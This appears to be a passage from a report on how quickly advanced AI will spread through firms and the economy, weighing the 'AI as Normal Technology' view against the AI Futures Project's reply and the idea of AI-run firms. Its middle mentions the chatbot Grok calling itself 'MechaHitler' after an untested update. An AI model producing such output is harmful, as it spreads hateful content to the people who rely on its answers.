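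The J-curve makes early evidence about any new technology hard to interpret. When measured productivity falls after a firm buys AI, the firm may be building something valuable or wasting its money, and the two look much the same for the first few years. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged that AI-related assets had a small but growing effect on the official productivity figures.

Advanced AI could make the dip shallower and shorter. If AI systems designed the firm's new processes in a month for $50,000, the ten workers could stay in production for most of the two years. They would still have to learn the new processes, as long as people were doing the work.

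### Finding out what to build

The example assumes that the firm knows which new processes it needs. Early adopters of mechanized cotton spinning in France didn't know this. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied records of individual French plants from the early nineteenth century and from around 1840. Hand spinners had worked at home, but the new machines required them to work together in a factory, and the first mill owners had few good examples of how to run one.

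Productivity in the early mills was low on average and varied widely. It grew quickly over the following decades, largely because the least productive mills disappeared. Juhász and colleagues did not find this pattern in industries where new technology had not required firms to reorganize. They conclude that mill owners were learning by trial and error how to organize a mill, and that later entrants could adopt methods others had already tested.

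The industry improved partly by replacing badly organized firms, and the time this took depended on how long a bad mill could survive. An AI system with data on the layout, staffing and output of every mill could have told an owner within a day that his was badly arranged, but only after some mills had run long enough to show what worked.

The best use of a technology may also be one that people did not first have in mind. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) imagines a farmer in 1885 who has heard of electric light and the motor car. The farmer could easily foresee a lamp in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. The larger gains came from electric water pumps and from tractors, which needed new ploughs, wheels suited to different crops, larger farms, grain stores and mechanics. Farmers in 1885 had no example of this arrangement to copy. AI could shorten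 the search by proposing and testing many designs, though tests that required growing a crop would still have to wait for the harvest.

### Conflicts inside the firm

A firm that knows what to do may still not do it, because the people who would have to make the change may lose by it. Atkin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a study of football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They invented a die, a tool for stamping out the panels of a ball, that wasted less artificial leather, the main raw material, and gave it to randomly selected firms. Nearly all the firms stood to gain from it, even after counting its costs, but 15 months later very few were using it.

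Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, with no reward for saving material, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first. A cutter who became 10% slower would lose 10% of his pay while he was learning, and the owner would keep the whole saving on material. So cutters had a reason to discourage the change, and some misled the owner about what the die was worth.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. At a random selection of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it competently. Adoption rose significantly. The bonus was small compared with what a firm stood to gain, so an owner could have paid it himself. Most owners had not, which suggests that they didn't know how much they were losing or didn't see why their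 cutters disliked the die. The experiment covered only one industry in one city, but the result is more striking because the tool was so simple that it required almost no other reorganization.

At the American telephone company AT&T, the number of things that had to change together was more of an obstacle than disputes over pay. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the company took so long to replace the operators who connected calls by hand, who had once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, and the change then took decades.

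Nearly every other part of the business had developed around the manual switchboard, so replacing the operators meant changing much of the company at the same time. Subscribers, for example, needed telephones with dials. Automatic switching was also profitable only in large markets at first, and it spread to smaller ones as the equipment improved. Faster planning might have let the big cities start switching earlier, but it would have done little for a small town where a few operators were still cheaper than the machine.

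### What AI changes, and what it leaves to be settled

For an existing firm, AI is at first one more technology to adopt. How much reorganization this requires depends on what the AI does. Bryan points out that an office worker can try a chatbot without anyone else changing anything. But an AI agent that negotiates with suppliers affects what he calls the architecture of the firm, meaning relatively fixed things such as who reports to whom, what managers know how to do, and what the firm has promised its partners. He expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years.

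Suppose a car maker asks an AI agent to choose a new supplier for a part. The agent has to find out from people in the factory how well each part works. Workers who would lose from the change can hide how much time the new part saves, as the Sialkot cutters did. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. Bryan's short article relies on historical and economic analogies rather than measurements, so it gives good reasons to expect a delay but no way to calculate its length.

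Evidence from firms' use of AI so far is consistent with his view. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of generative AI. Workers using it were 20 to 60% more productive in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% more productive in field experiments. The gains were generally smaller in studies of ordinary use. Traditional companies often changed their organization very little, even when individual workers became more productive. In open-source software, where contributors can rearrange their work more freely, developers spent more time on code and less on managing projects.

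This resembles the mills that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The resemblance does not prove that a surge will follow once firms reorganize, because many technologies with disappointing early results never improved on them. The review also dates from September 2025, and more than 70% of the experiments it covers involve simple, well-defined tasks, so it provides little evidence about agents that can take over longer pieces of work.

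Earlier reorganizations can make the next one easier. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) examined whether firms that took up remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic were quicker to adopt generative AI. Schubert used data on nearly all online job advertisements in the United States and measured a firm's adoption of generative AI by how much its advertisements mentioned it.

A simple comparison of firms would mislead, because a firm with many programmers might adopt both remote work and generative AI for the same reason. Schubert therefore looked for differences in remote work that came from outside the firm. Some firms faced pressure to offer remote jobs because they hired in labour markets where their competitors for staff were likely to offer them. Where this pressure raised the remote share of a firm's job advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021–2022, the share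 mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 rose by 0.4 points. When he compared occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. He got similar results when he used the length of local commutes before the pandemic as the source of pressure.

Schubert's explanation is that remote work led firms to invest in cloud systems, data storage and security, and to hire people with technical and managerial skills, all of which they could reuse for AI. In calls with investors, companies mention many of the same investments in connection with both technologies. The effect was much larger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to make up for the resulting losses.

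The effect is small in absolute terms, at 0.4 percentage points, or four advertisements in a thousand. Advertisements also show what a firm wants from new employees, not how much its current staff use AI, so a firm that trains its own staff would look like a slow adopter. And the method works only if pressure from other employers affected AI adoption through remote work alone. This may not hold where those employers were also early users of AI, although Schubert controls for industry, earlier technical skills and how well each firm's work suits AI.

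If his explanation is right, quick adopters are ahead partly because they have software and data systems that advanced AI could build for slow ones. A manufacturer that still keeps its records in filing cabinets and old spreadsheets could have AI systems copy, check and connect them in days, for a small fraction of what consultants would charge. That might remove much of a slow adopter's disadvantage. The new systems would also be in place when the next technology arrived, whether or not it involved AI.

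Software written by AI would still have to get through the firm's own procedures. Bryan notes that IT departments evaluate software as though it always came in large purchases from outside vendors. If AI can write a program for a single project, that review may take longer than the programming. Suppose a firm needs nine months to write a program and three months to approve it. If AI writes it in a day, the wait falls from twelve months to about three, nearly all of it for approval. The firm could also use AI to review the program, but someone would first have to change the approval rules and agree to take the blame for any mistake.

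Suppliers have long had a reason to help customers reorganize. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Devine explains that the gains from unit drive did not come automatically, and that an electricity company needed more demand to make its large new generators profitable. AI developers now do something similar. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, report that OpenAI places "Forward Deployed Engineers" with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. The engineers have also worked directly with farmers on personalized recommendations for applying pesticides.

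Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies are reluctantly accepting that success depends on the hard work of building products and getting people to use them. It does show that a capable model was not enough for these customers, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because much of such an engineer's work is skilled computer work: reading the customer's data, connecting systems and testing the result. Advanced AI could by definition do that work, including for thousands of small firms to which no developer would send an engineer. Detroit Edison also found it easier to sell its service to firms building new plants than to firms that already had their own generators, and free engineering did not change that.

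The engineer also has to get people to cooperate, and AI would help with only some of this. If the owner of a Sialkot workshop had an AI system that measured how much leather each die wasted and how many panels each man cut, a cutter could no longer persuade him that the new die was useless. The system could also work out a piece rate that left the cutter no worse off and still gave the owner most of the saving. Because each man has so little at stake, they might reach agreement within an afternoon if the offer was fair.

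Reorganizing would be harder if the new arrangement eliminated the cutter's job, or the manager's. A firm that merges two purchasing departments needs one head of purchasing instead of two, and each current head knows things about suppliers that the other doesn't. AI could draft the plan overnight and estimate what each would lose. The firm would still have to decide who goes and what to pay them, and until it did, both would have good reason to find faults in the plan. New firms avoid this problem because they have no departments to merge.

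## The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Most of the delays described so far had causes outside the machine, such as the price of corn, the layout of a mill or the way a cutter was paid. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They offer this as the median outcome they expect and give no probabilities. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

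### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. They keep the usual first two, invention (new AI methods) and innovation (products that use them), but split the third into adoption and diffusion. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and what they call diffusion is the slower adjustment of organizations, laws and norms around it. Narayanan gives an example, a measure and limits for each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. The table combines these with the limits in the essay.

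| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas; hardware |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Unreliability; unwritten knowledge; private data |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

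They rest little on the first limit, because they think AI's effects would arrive slowly even if research sped up without bound.

At the product stage, the main obstacle is what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. Suppose an AI agent books business trips in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it books about 60% of trips without a mistake. A demonstration would look impressive, but few firms would let the agent spend money unsupervised. Developers need experience from real use to close the gap, and they can't gather it quickly where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI will have to repeat part of its learning in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization. Patel agrees, though he expects AI to have far larger effects than they do.

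Their essay also stressed how much ordinary software a product needs around its AI model. Social networks' recommendation systems use general machine-learning models, but a whole system can include about a million lines of hand-written code. This limit has since weakened. On their site, Kapoor and Narayanan and their co-authors describe a January 2026 experiment in which Wilson Lin, of the software company Cursor, had hundreds of AI agents build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote more than a million lines in one week, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary users. The same group examined Google's claim of May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. Still, the group accepts that agents can now work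 on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. It also reports that agents' average accuracy has risen drastically, while their reliability has improved much more slowly. The delay therefore comes increasingly from making the code dependable rather than from writing it.

The last two stages require people to change what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor think individual habits change slowly but predictably. Reforms that need many people to agree are much less predictable, so estimates of how long AI will take to spread are least certain for the stage Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

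### Why a better model would not remove the limits

The core claim of the normal-technology view is that many of the limits on AI's spread lie outside the AI system, so no improvement in its technical design can overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in their September 2025 guide on the site AI as Normal Technology, and they apply it even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Such a system might become very capable quickly, but a hospital would still have to decide what to let it do.

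They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, disappointed many people. They predict that AI's effects will come slowly even as its capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to speed up steps that no longer cause most of the delay. Earlier technologies made typing, searching and calculating quick, and the remaining steps are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. Suppose a court case takes 40 weeks, of which the lawyers spend four on drafting. An AI system that drafts everything in a minute shortens the case by 10%, and a system ten times faster would save less than a minute more. The gain could also disappear, because they expect competition in law and science to turn higher productivity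 into an arms race. If both sides file five times as many documents, the judge needs more time to read them.

The argument that greater capability cannot remove barriers "outside the AI system" is strongest where the barrier is someone's consent, such as a regulator's approval, which even advanced AI could not supply. It is much weaker where the barrier is unfinished work, because whether that work stays undone depends on what the AI can do. A firm's disordered records lie outside a chatbot that answers questions about them, but advanced AI could put them in order.

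*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) reports a related observation by the economist Anton Korinek that skilled workers have traditionally worked out how to use new technologies in new settings. If AI took over this role, it could speed up its own spread. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people do the learning that follows a new product, which fairly describes AI so far but may not hold for advanced AI.

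### The reply: bold adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make most estimates of AI's limits obsolete. They also dispute the argument about diffusion itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that the adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They drew on about 50 cases they had compiled of software used to predict what individuals would do or what would happen to them, such as who would commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, which the medical software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of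 cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, and after they restored it, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

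Its second objection is that AI is unusually easy to fit into existing work because it is so general. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire technicians and train its doctors, but a doctor can consult a chatbot by typing a question, much as a lawyer might turn to a paralegal. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, adds that AI might in future adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier technologies. That would remove much of the need for the kind of reorganization that delayed the adoption of electric motors in factories.

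Bold adopters set the pace for the first uses of a technology. Whether they also set the average pace of adoption depends on how fast they can take customers from cautious firms or frighten those firms into following. Suppose bold firms have 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 30% a year. They will have half the market after about 11 years. If the ratio doubles each year, they will need a little over four. If licences or long contracts keep customers from switching, they may never reach half. Grok could reach millions of people overnight because they already used the website it ran on, and few of them had much to lose from a wrong answer.

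The AI Futures Project's forecast, however, depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military, so it doesn't require the average firm to move quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. As evidence about the other two groups, the project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. It accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms must build robots or refit factories, but doesn't think these are insurmountable. So the two sides partly disagree about whose adoption matters. AI might transform AI research in two years while most dentists, builders and furniture makers work much as before, and both sides could then claim to have been right.

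### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

The AI Futures Project argues that professionals have adopted AI without waiting for their institutions, citing a 2024 survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of the project's members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, finds this figure believable. He and a growing number of his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for problems.

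Narayanan and Kapoor use a survey by the American Medical Association to reach the opposite conclusion. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2024 about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Clinical decisions also include choosing a drug or checking a dose, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 76%. The surveys probably also differed in which doctors answered or in how often a doctor had to use AI to be counted. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence of how common it was for doctors to use AI for clinical decisions.

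The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. If this rise followed a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% would take about 19 months, compared with 4 to 12 years for hybrid corn. Lawyers may have been that quick to try a chatbot at least once, but "using AI" covers very different kinds of work. Narayanan separates tasks that process information, such as translation, search and redacting documents, from those that require judgement, such as building a legal argument. The 79% includes both lawyers who use AI to translate a contract and those who use it to write a brief.

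Even if the percentages are unreliable, the AI Futures Project makes a good point about how AI reached these professions. Doctors and lawyers began using it without waiting for a hospital or law firm to buy it, some of them against their employer's policy, so this kind of use avoided the delay that committees used to cause. But the two sides are describing much the same use. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a second opinion from a chatbot sensible, since even an unreliable system can help find errors. The doctor still makes the decision and remains liable for it. Informal use can spread quickly partly because it doesn't change who decides or who is liable, and for the same reason it does little to change how many patients a hospital can treat.

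### How many people use AI, and how much

In response to figures like these, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the economic effect depends on how many of them use it, and how deeply.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example is the low use of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added these models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. That figure predates August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick and slow answers, a change that Narayanan and Kapoor say dramatically increased the use of thinking models. The example supports their argument in that people ignored a better tool that was a click away. But the problem was also fixed quickly, because the software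 began deciding when a slower model was worth the wait, so users didn't have to learn this themselves.

They raise a similar objection to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Curious people can try a tool in that time, but it is too short for anyone to rearrange their work around it. They report that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Fink and colleagues give a figure far higher than either number, 500 million monthly users in mid-2023, so these sources must be counting different things.

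Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a study by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. But as Narayanan points out, people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The corresponding estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it.

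The same study found that only 20% of people had adopted personal computers three years after their first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while a chatbot may be free, and that computers may have spread faster when measured by hours of use. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This objection is fair for rare and important decisions but weaker for the economy as a whole, where large gains in output normally require AI to take part in a large share of the work.

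Measured by number of users, AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies. Appel and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, and note that the internet took around five years to reach a level of adoption that AI reached in two. This is partly because AI runs on computers and networks that people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has removed one source of delay. In the 1990s, people often waited years for computers to become affordable before they got the internet at home, and many learned to use it in the meantime at work or at a friend's house. People now get access to AI immediately and have to learn to use it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think this change has made diffusion slightly faster, but that it feels much faster because everyone must keep deciding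 whether to use each new capability.

### What company records add

Most evidence on firms' use of AI comes from surveys. These can include firms that don't use AI, but they depend on what respondents remember. AI companies can instead record how customers use their products. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the results, and the other two were its paid contractors. The data cover only this product and end in March 2026.

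The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold, doubling every four and a half months, so roughly half of the total growth came from existing customers. The amount of useful work may not have grown as much, because newer models may give longer answers, and a report that nobody reads adds as much to the total as a useful one of the same length.

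Among public companies in the United States, adopters tended to be large, established firms. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million. Adopters had also spent more in earlier years on research and on selling, general and administrative costs, which Chatterji and colleagues use as a rough measure of investment in organization. This fits the idea that AI, like electric motors, brings the greatest returns to firms that have made complementary investments. However, the comparison leaves out start-ups and private firms, and some companies counted as non-adopters may have been using another company's AI.

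Many kinds of employees in these organizations used ChatGPT, but some used it much more than others. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The people with the most authority to reorganize a firm therefore used ChatGPT less than early-career workers did, although one message from an executive may matter more than ten from a junior employee. In a given week, over half of active users used ChatGPT for help with documentation or technical writing. Nearly all use involved chatbots and similar tools rather than agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

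Appel and colleagues examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and classed some as "directive", meaning that the user gave Claude a complete task with little further discussion. The directive share rose from 27% around the end of 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, 77% of use followed a pattern of automation, compared with about half in the chatbot. These are shares of Claude use rather than of all work, so a firm that used Claude only to automate one small task would still count toward the 77%.

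They also compared countries by dividing each one's share of Claude's use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. This resembles the gap in depth of use that Comin and Mestieri found for other recent technologies. Anyone in these countries with a browser and permission to open an account could try Claude, so the gap has more to do with income, skills and the kind of work people do than with when the technology arrived.

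Narayanan and Kapoor use economic indicators to assess the last of their four stages. In May 2026, they discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy but not about AI's dangers. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures are evidence against claims that AI had already transformed the economy by then. They don't show how fast the transformation will come, partly because of the J-curve in measured productivity.

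### Slow diffusion or missing capability

All this evidence concerns AI as a tool that people use, and it suggests that very many people use it for a fairly small part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that people and organizations adapt slowly. Others, including Patel, conclude that current AI lacks abilities employers need, above all the ability to learn on the job, and that employers would adopt it quickly if it had them.

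A clerk might work 40 hours a week and use AI for one of them. If AI could reliably do ten hours of her work, habit or office rules are keeping her from using it for the other nine. If it could do only 90 minutes, because the rest requires knowledge it can't pick up, she is already using most of what it offers. A survey would record one hour in both cases. Telling them apart would require measuring how much of the work in her particular office AI could do. Benchmarks don't measure that, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that tests such as bar exams overstate how useful AI is in practice.

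The neglect of thinking models is evidence for the slow-diffusion explanation, because people only had to select them and hardly anyone did. Narayanan offers radiology as another case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. That suggests a barrier other than capability. It could also mean that radiologists do important things that nobody has listed as abilities, such as discussing an ambiguous scan with a surgeon.

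The ChatGPT Enterprise data offer some evidence against this view. If the pace depended on each firm's own learning, firms in their second year with the product should use it more than firms in their first. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of adopters at once, however long they had had the product. They infer that something affecting all customers caused this. It could have been better models, new product features, a change in the length of answers, or a general fear of falling behind. Whatever the cause, existing customers expanded their use quickly, which is hard to explain if each firm had to go through a fixed period of adjustment.

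Appel and colleagues say that directive use of Claude may have risen because the models improved or because users learned through practice what they can safely delegate. They also suggest that many firms can't use AI for complex work until they have collected the right information for it, which may require expensive work on data systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a missing complementary investment. Someone who attributes the delay to the AI's limitations could reply that a good new employee finds things out by asking colleagues, and doesn't need the firm to rebuild its databases first.

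Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. If slow adaptation explains most of the shallow use, advanced AI sold as a tool would also spread slowly. If missing capability explains most of it, today's figures are weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AI that had the missing abilities.

### What would count against the normal-technology view

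Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however capable AI becomes, so no benchmark result can refute them. Their view could prove wrong if AI came to do a wide range of jobs dependably in real workplaces and then, within a few years, ordinary firms used it deeply. This would show up in the hours people use it, in how firms organize work and eventually in productivity, including in sectors where mistakes have serious consequences. If dependable AI had been on sale for ten years and most firms still used it for only an hour a week, that would be strong evidence for their view. Neither test is possible yet, because AI is not dependable across a wide range of real jobs.

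The share of work hours in which people use AI would give the earliest warning, but only if surveys become more precise. Suppose that share was 2% in 2024 and follows a logistic curve. If it takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%, it reaches about 3% in 2026 and half of all hours about 18 years after 2024. If the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it doubles every year, the share reaches 7.5% in 2026 and half within six years of 2024. The 2024 estimate ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%, so an estimate of 3% in 2026 would not even show that use had grown.

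Narayanan and Kapoor have made one prediction with a date. When the AI Futures Project asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They also plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, so that it gives warning when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that their claims about other barriers would then come under much greater strain. In a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than off by a few years.

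The view is harder to test because it is partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI should be outside the AI system itself, and that people should stay in control of what it does. If governments and firms follow this advice, AI will spread more slowly in some areas because people chose caution. Slow adoption would then match the prediction without showing that faster adoption was impossible.

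Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also applies mainly to AI that enters existing organizations. In discussing Thompson's essay, they treat the misuse of AI separately, because an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A new firm would avoid much of that process too, although it would still need customers and permits. In their original essay, they considered "AI organizations" that AI developers would control and run alongside traditional ones. They opposed the idea, arguing that it would give AI systems more power and make the risks worse, but they did not argue that such organizations would be slow.

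## The case that AI workers and AI-run firms would remove the human causes

On the normal-technology view, AI adoption will be slow mainly because people have to learn to use AI and agree to make room for it. According to the bypass argument, such delays slowed earlier technologies but would not slow advanced AI, which could do the learning and reorganizing itself. One version of the argument is mainly about how fast firms would adopt AI if AI workers could join them much as new employees do. In the other, new AI-run firms take customers from old firms that can't change. This version also applies to how fast an economy would adopt every other technology, since AI would be making the decisions.

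### An AI worker as a new employee

In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responds to people who say that new technologies take a long time to enter the economy by pointing to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants, who he says do so immediately. He argues that however they manage it, AI with the same abilities could do it too.

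Which past cases seem relevant depends on what AI is compared to. If AI resembles the electric motor, the record suggests that adoption will take decades, because people have to work out where a motor would be most useful. If it resembles a trained engineer who moves from Lagos to Toronto, the record suggests months or even weeks, because the engineer looks for an opening herself, learns the local software and asks her colleagues when she gets stuck.

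Byrnes has in mind AI that could found and run companies, do research, learn new skills and operate robots after very little practice. This is broader than this report's definition of advanced AI, which covers only work at a computer. He stresses that no such AI exists yet, and that a current language model would fail badly if asked to start a company and run it for years. He complains that economists classify future AI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, when it would behave more like labour.

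The number of skilled immigrants is limited, but Byrnes thinks the number of AI workers could grow explosively. He combines the familiar ideas that additional workers find new things to do, because there is no fixed amount of work, and that products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them. If both held for AI workers, demand for them would not run out and each batch would cost less than the last. These workers would still need chips and electricity, so physical lags could slow this growth even if every employer wanted more AI workers.

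Patel goes further, arguing that an AI worker would be much easier to hire than a person. Hiring resembles what economists call a lemons market, where buyers can't easily tell good from bad and mistakes are expensive. Suppose a firm needs 20 bookkeepers and one new hire in four turns out badly. It would have to hire about 27 people to get 20 good ones. With AI, it could test one AI bookkeeper thoroughly and then run 20 copies.

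Patel therefore calls slow diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse for what AI models still can't do. His evidence is AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks firms would gladly spend trillions on AI that could match them. In December 2025 he put the companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below that.

The gap was probably smaller than he said. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, a ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with the head of Anthropic, that company alone took in $9 to 10 billion in 2025. Revenue is also a poor measure of capability, because it depends on price. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down to 2% of the wages it replaced, AI could do all $30 trillion worth of work and bring in only $600 billion.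 Revenue would also be low if firms were slow to adopt a perfectly capable AI worker.

When Patel put his claim to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei said that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, and that AI companies still had to do a lot of selling. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a rate that would close a gap of three orders of magnitude in three years, but he guessed that growth would start to level off during 2026. Amodei has an interest in how investors see that growth, but he also had reason to blame customers for any shortfall, and he instead described their adoption as fast.

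*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) contradicts Patel more directly. Based on experience building AI agents for several organizations, it says the main barriers are organizational, cultural and procedural, though this is practitioners' judgement rather than a measurement. It recommends studying how each process works, handing it to specialized agents and keeping people in charge overall. Patel could reply that a capable AI worker would make much of this preparation unnecessary, since a good new employee learns how the office works without anyone redesigning it first. The agents' inability to learn may partly explain the barriers that the people installing them see as organizational.

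Patel also gives a reason why impressive AI might add little economic value for a while and then a great deal. The best knowledge workers contribute a disproportionate share, so comparing AI with the median worker exaggerates what AI is worth. He thinks AI's effects could be explosive once it matches the best workers.

Cost can produce similar jumps. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organization that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after allowing for the risk of mistakes. Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim for $40, while the cost of using AI falls from $50 to $45 and then to $39. The insurer keeps using the clerk when AI costs $45, but moves the whole task to AI at $39. If switching adds $5 a claim, the insurer waits until AI costs less than $35. The model holds switching costs and organizational constraints fixed, but Patel expects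 AI workers to reduce them, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect many to persist.

Joining a firm also doesn't give a worker the power to change it. The engineer in Toronto fills an existing job and can't rearrange the company in her first month. An AI purchasing clerk might find a better welding machine on its first afternoon, but the committee that approves equipment would still meet once a quarter. Existing firms could therefore adopt AI workers very quickly and remain slow to adopt other technologies. The change would be larger if AI also had the authority to reorganize the firm.

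### Firms in which AI does everything

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Patel developed with the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Patel is only "25% sure" that such firms would work roughly this way. He expects their advantages to come less from the AIs' intelligence than from their being digital, since a company can copy software but not people.

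An AI-run firm could copy its best AI engineer, including skills the engineer can't put into words, or a whole team that works well together. Suppose a retailer wants to install a new stock system in 500 warehouses, and a team of specialists needs three months at each. One team would take 125 years. A human firm might train 25 teams and finish in five years, but some teams would be much better than others. An AI-run firm could make 500 copies of the best team and finish the planning, programming and testing everywhere in three months, though the shelves and scanners would still have to be delivered.

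Copying would change management as well. The head of Google can't follow the work of about 200,000 employees, so he relies on managers and filtered reports. Patel imagines copies of a single AI executive filling every management post and reviewing every product and software change. The copies would share one view of what the company should do, and would have no careers to protect at its expense. In a workshop like those in Sialkot, no cutter would then have a reason to mislead the owner about a new die.

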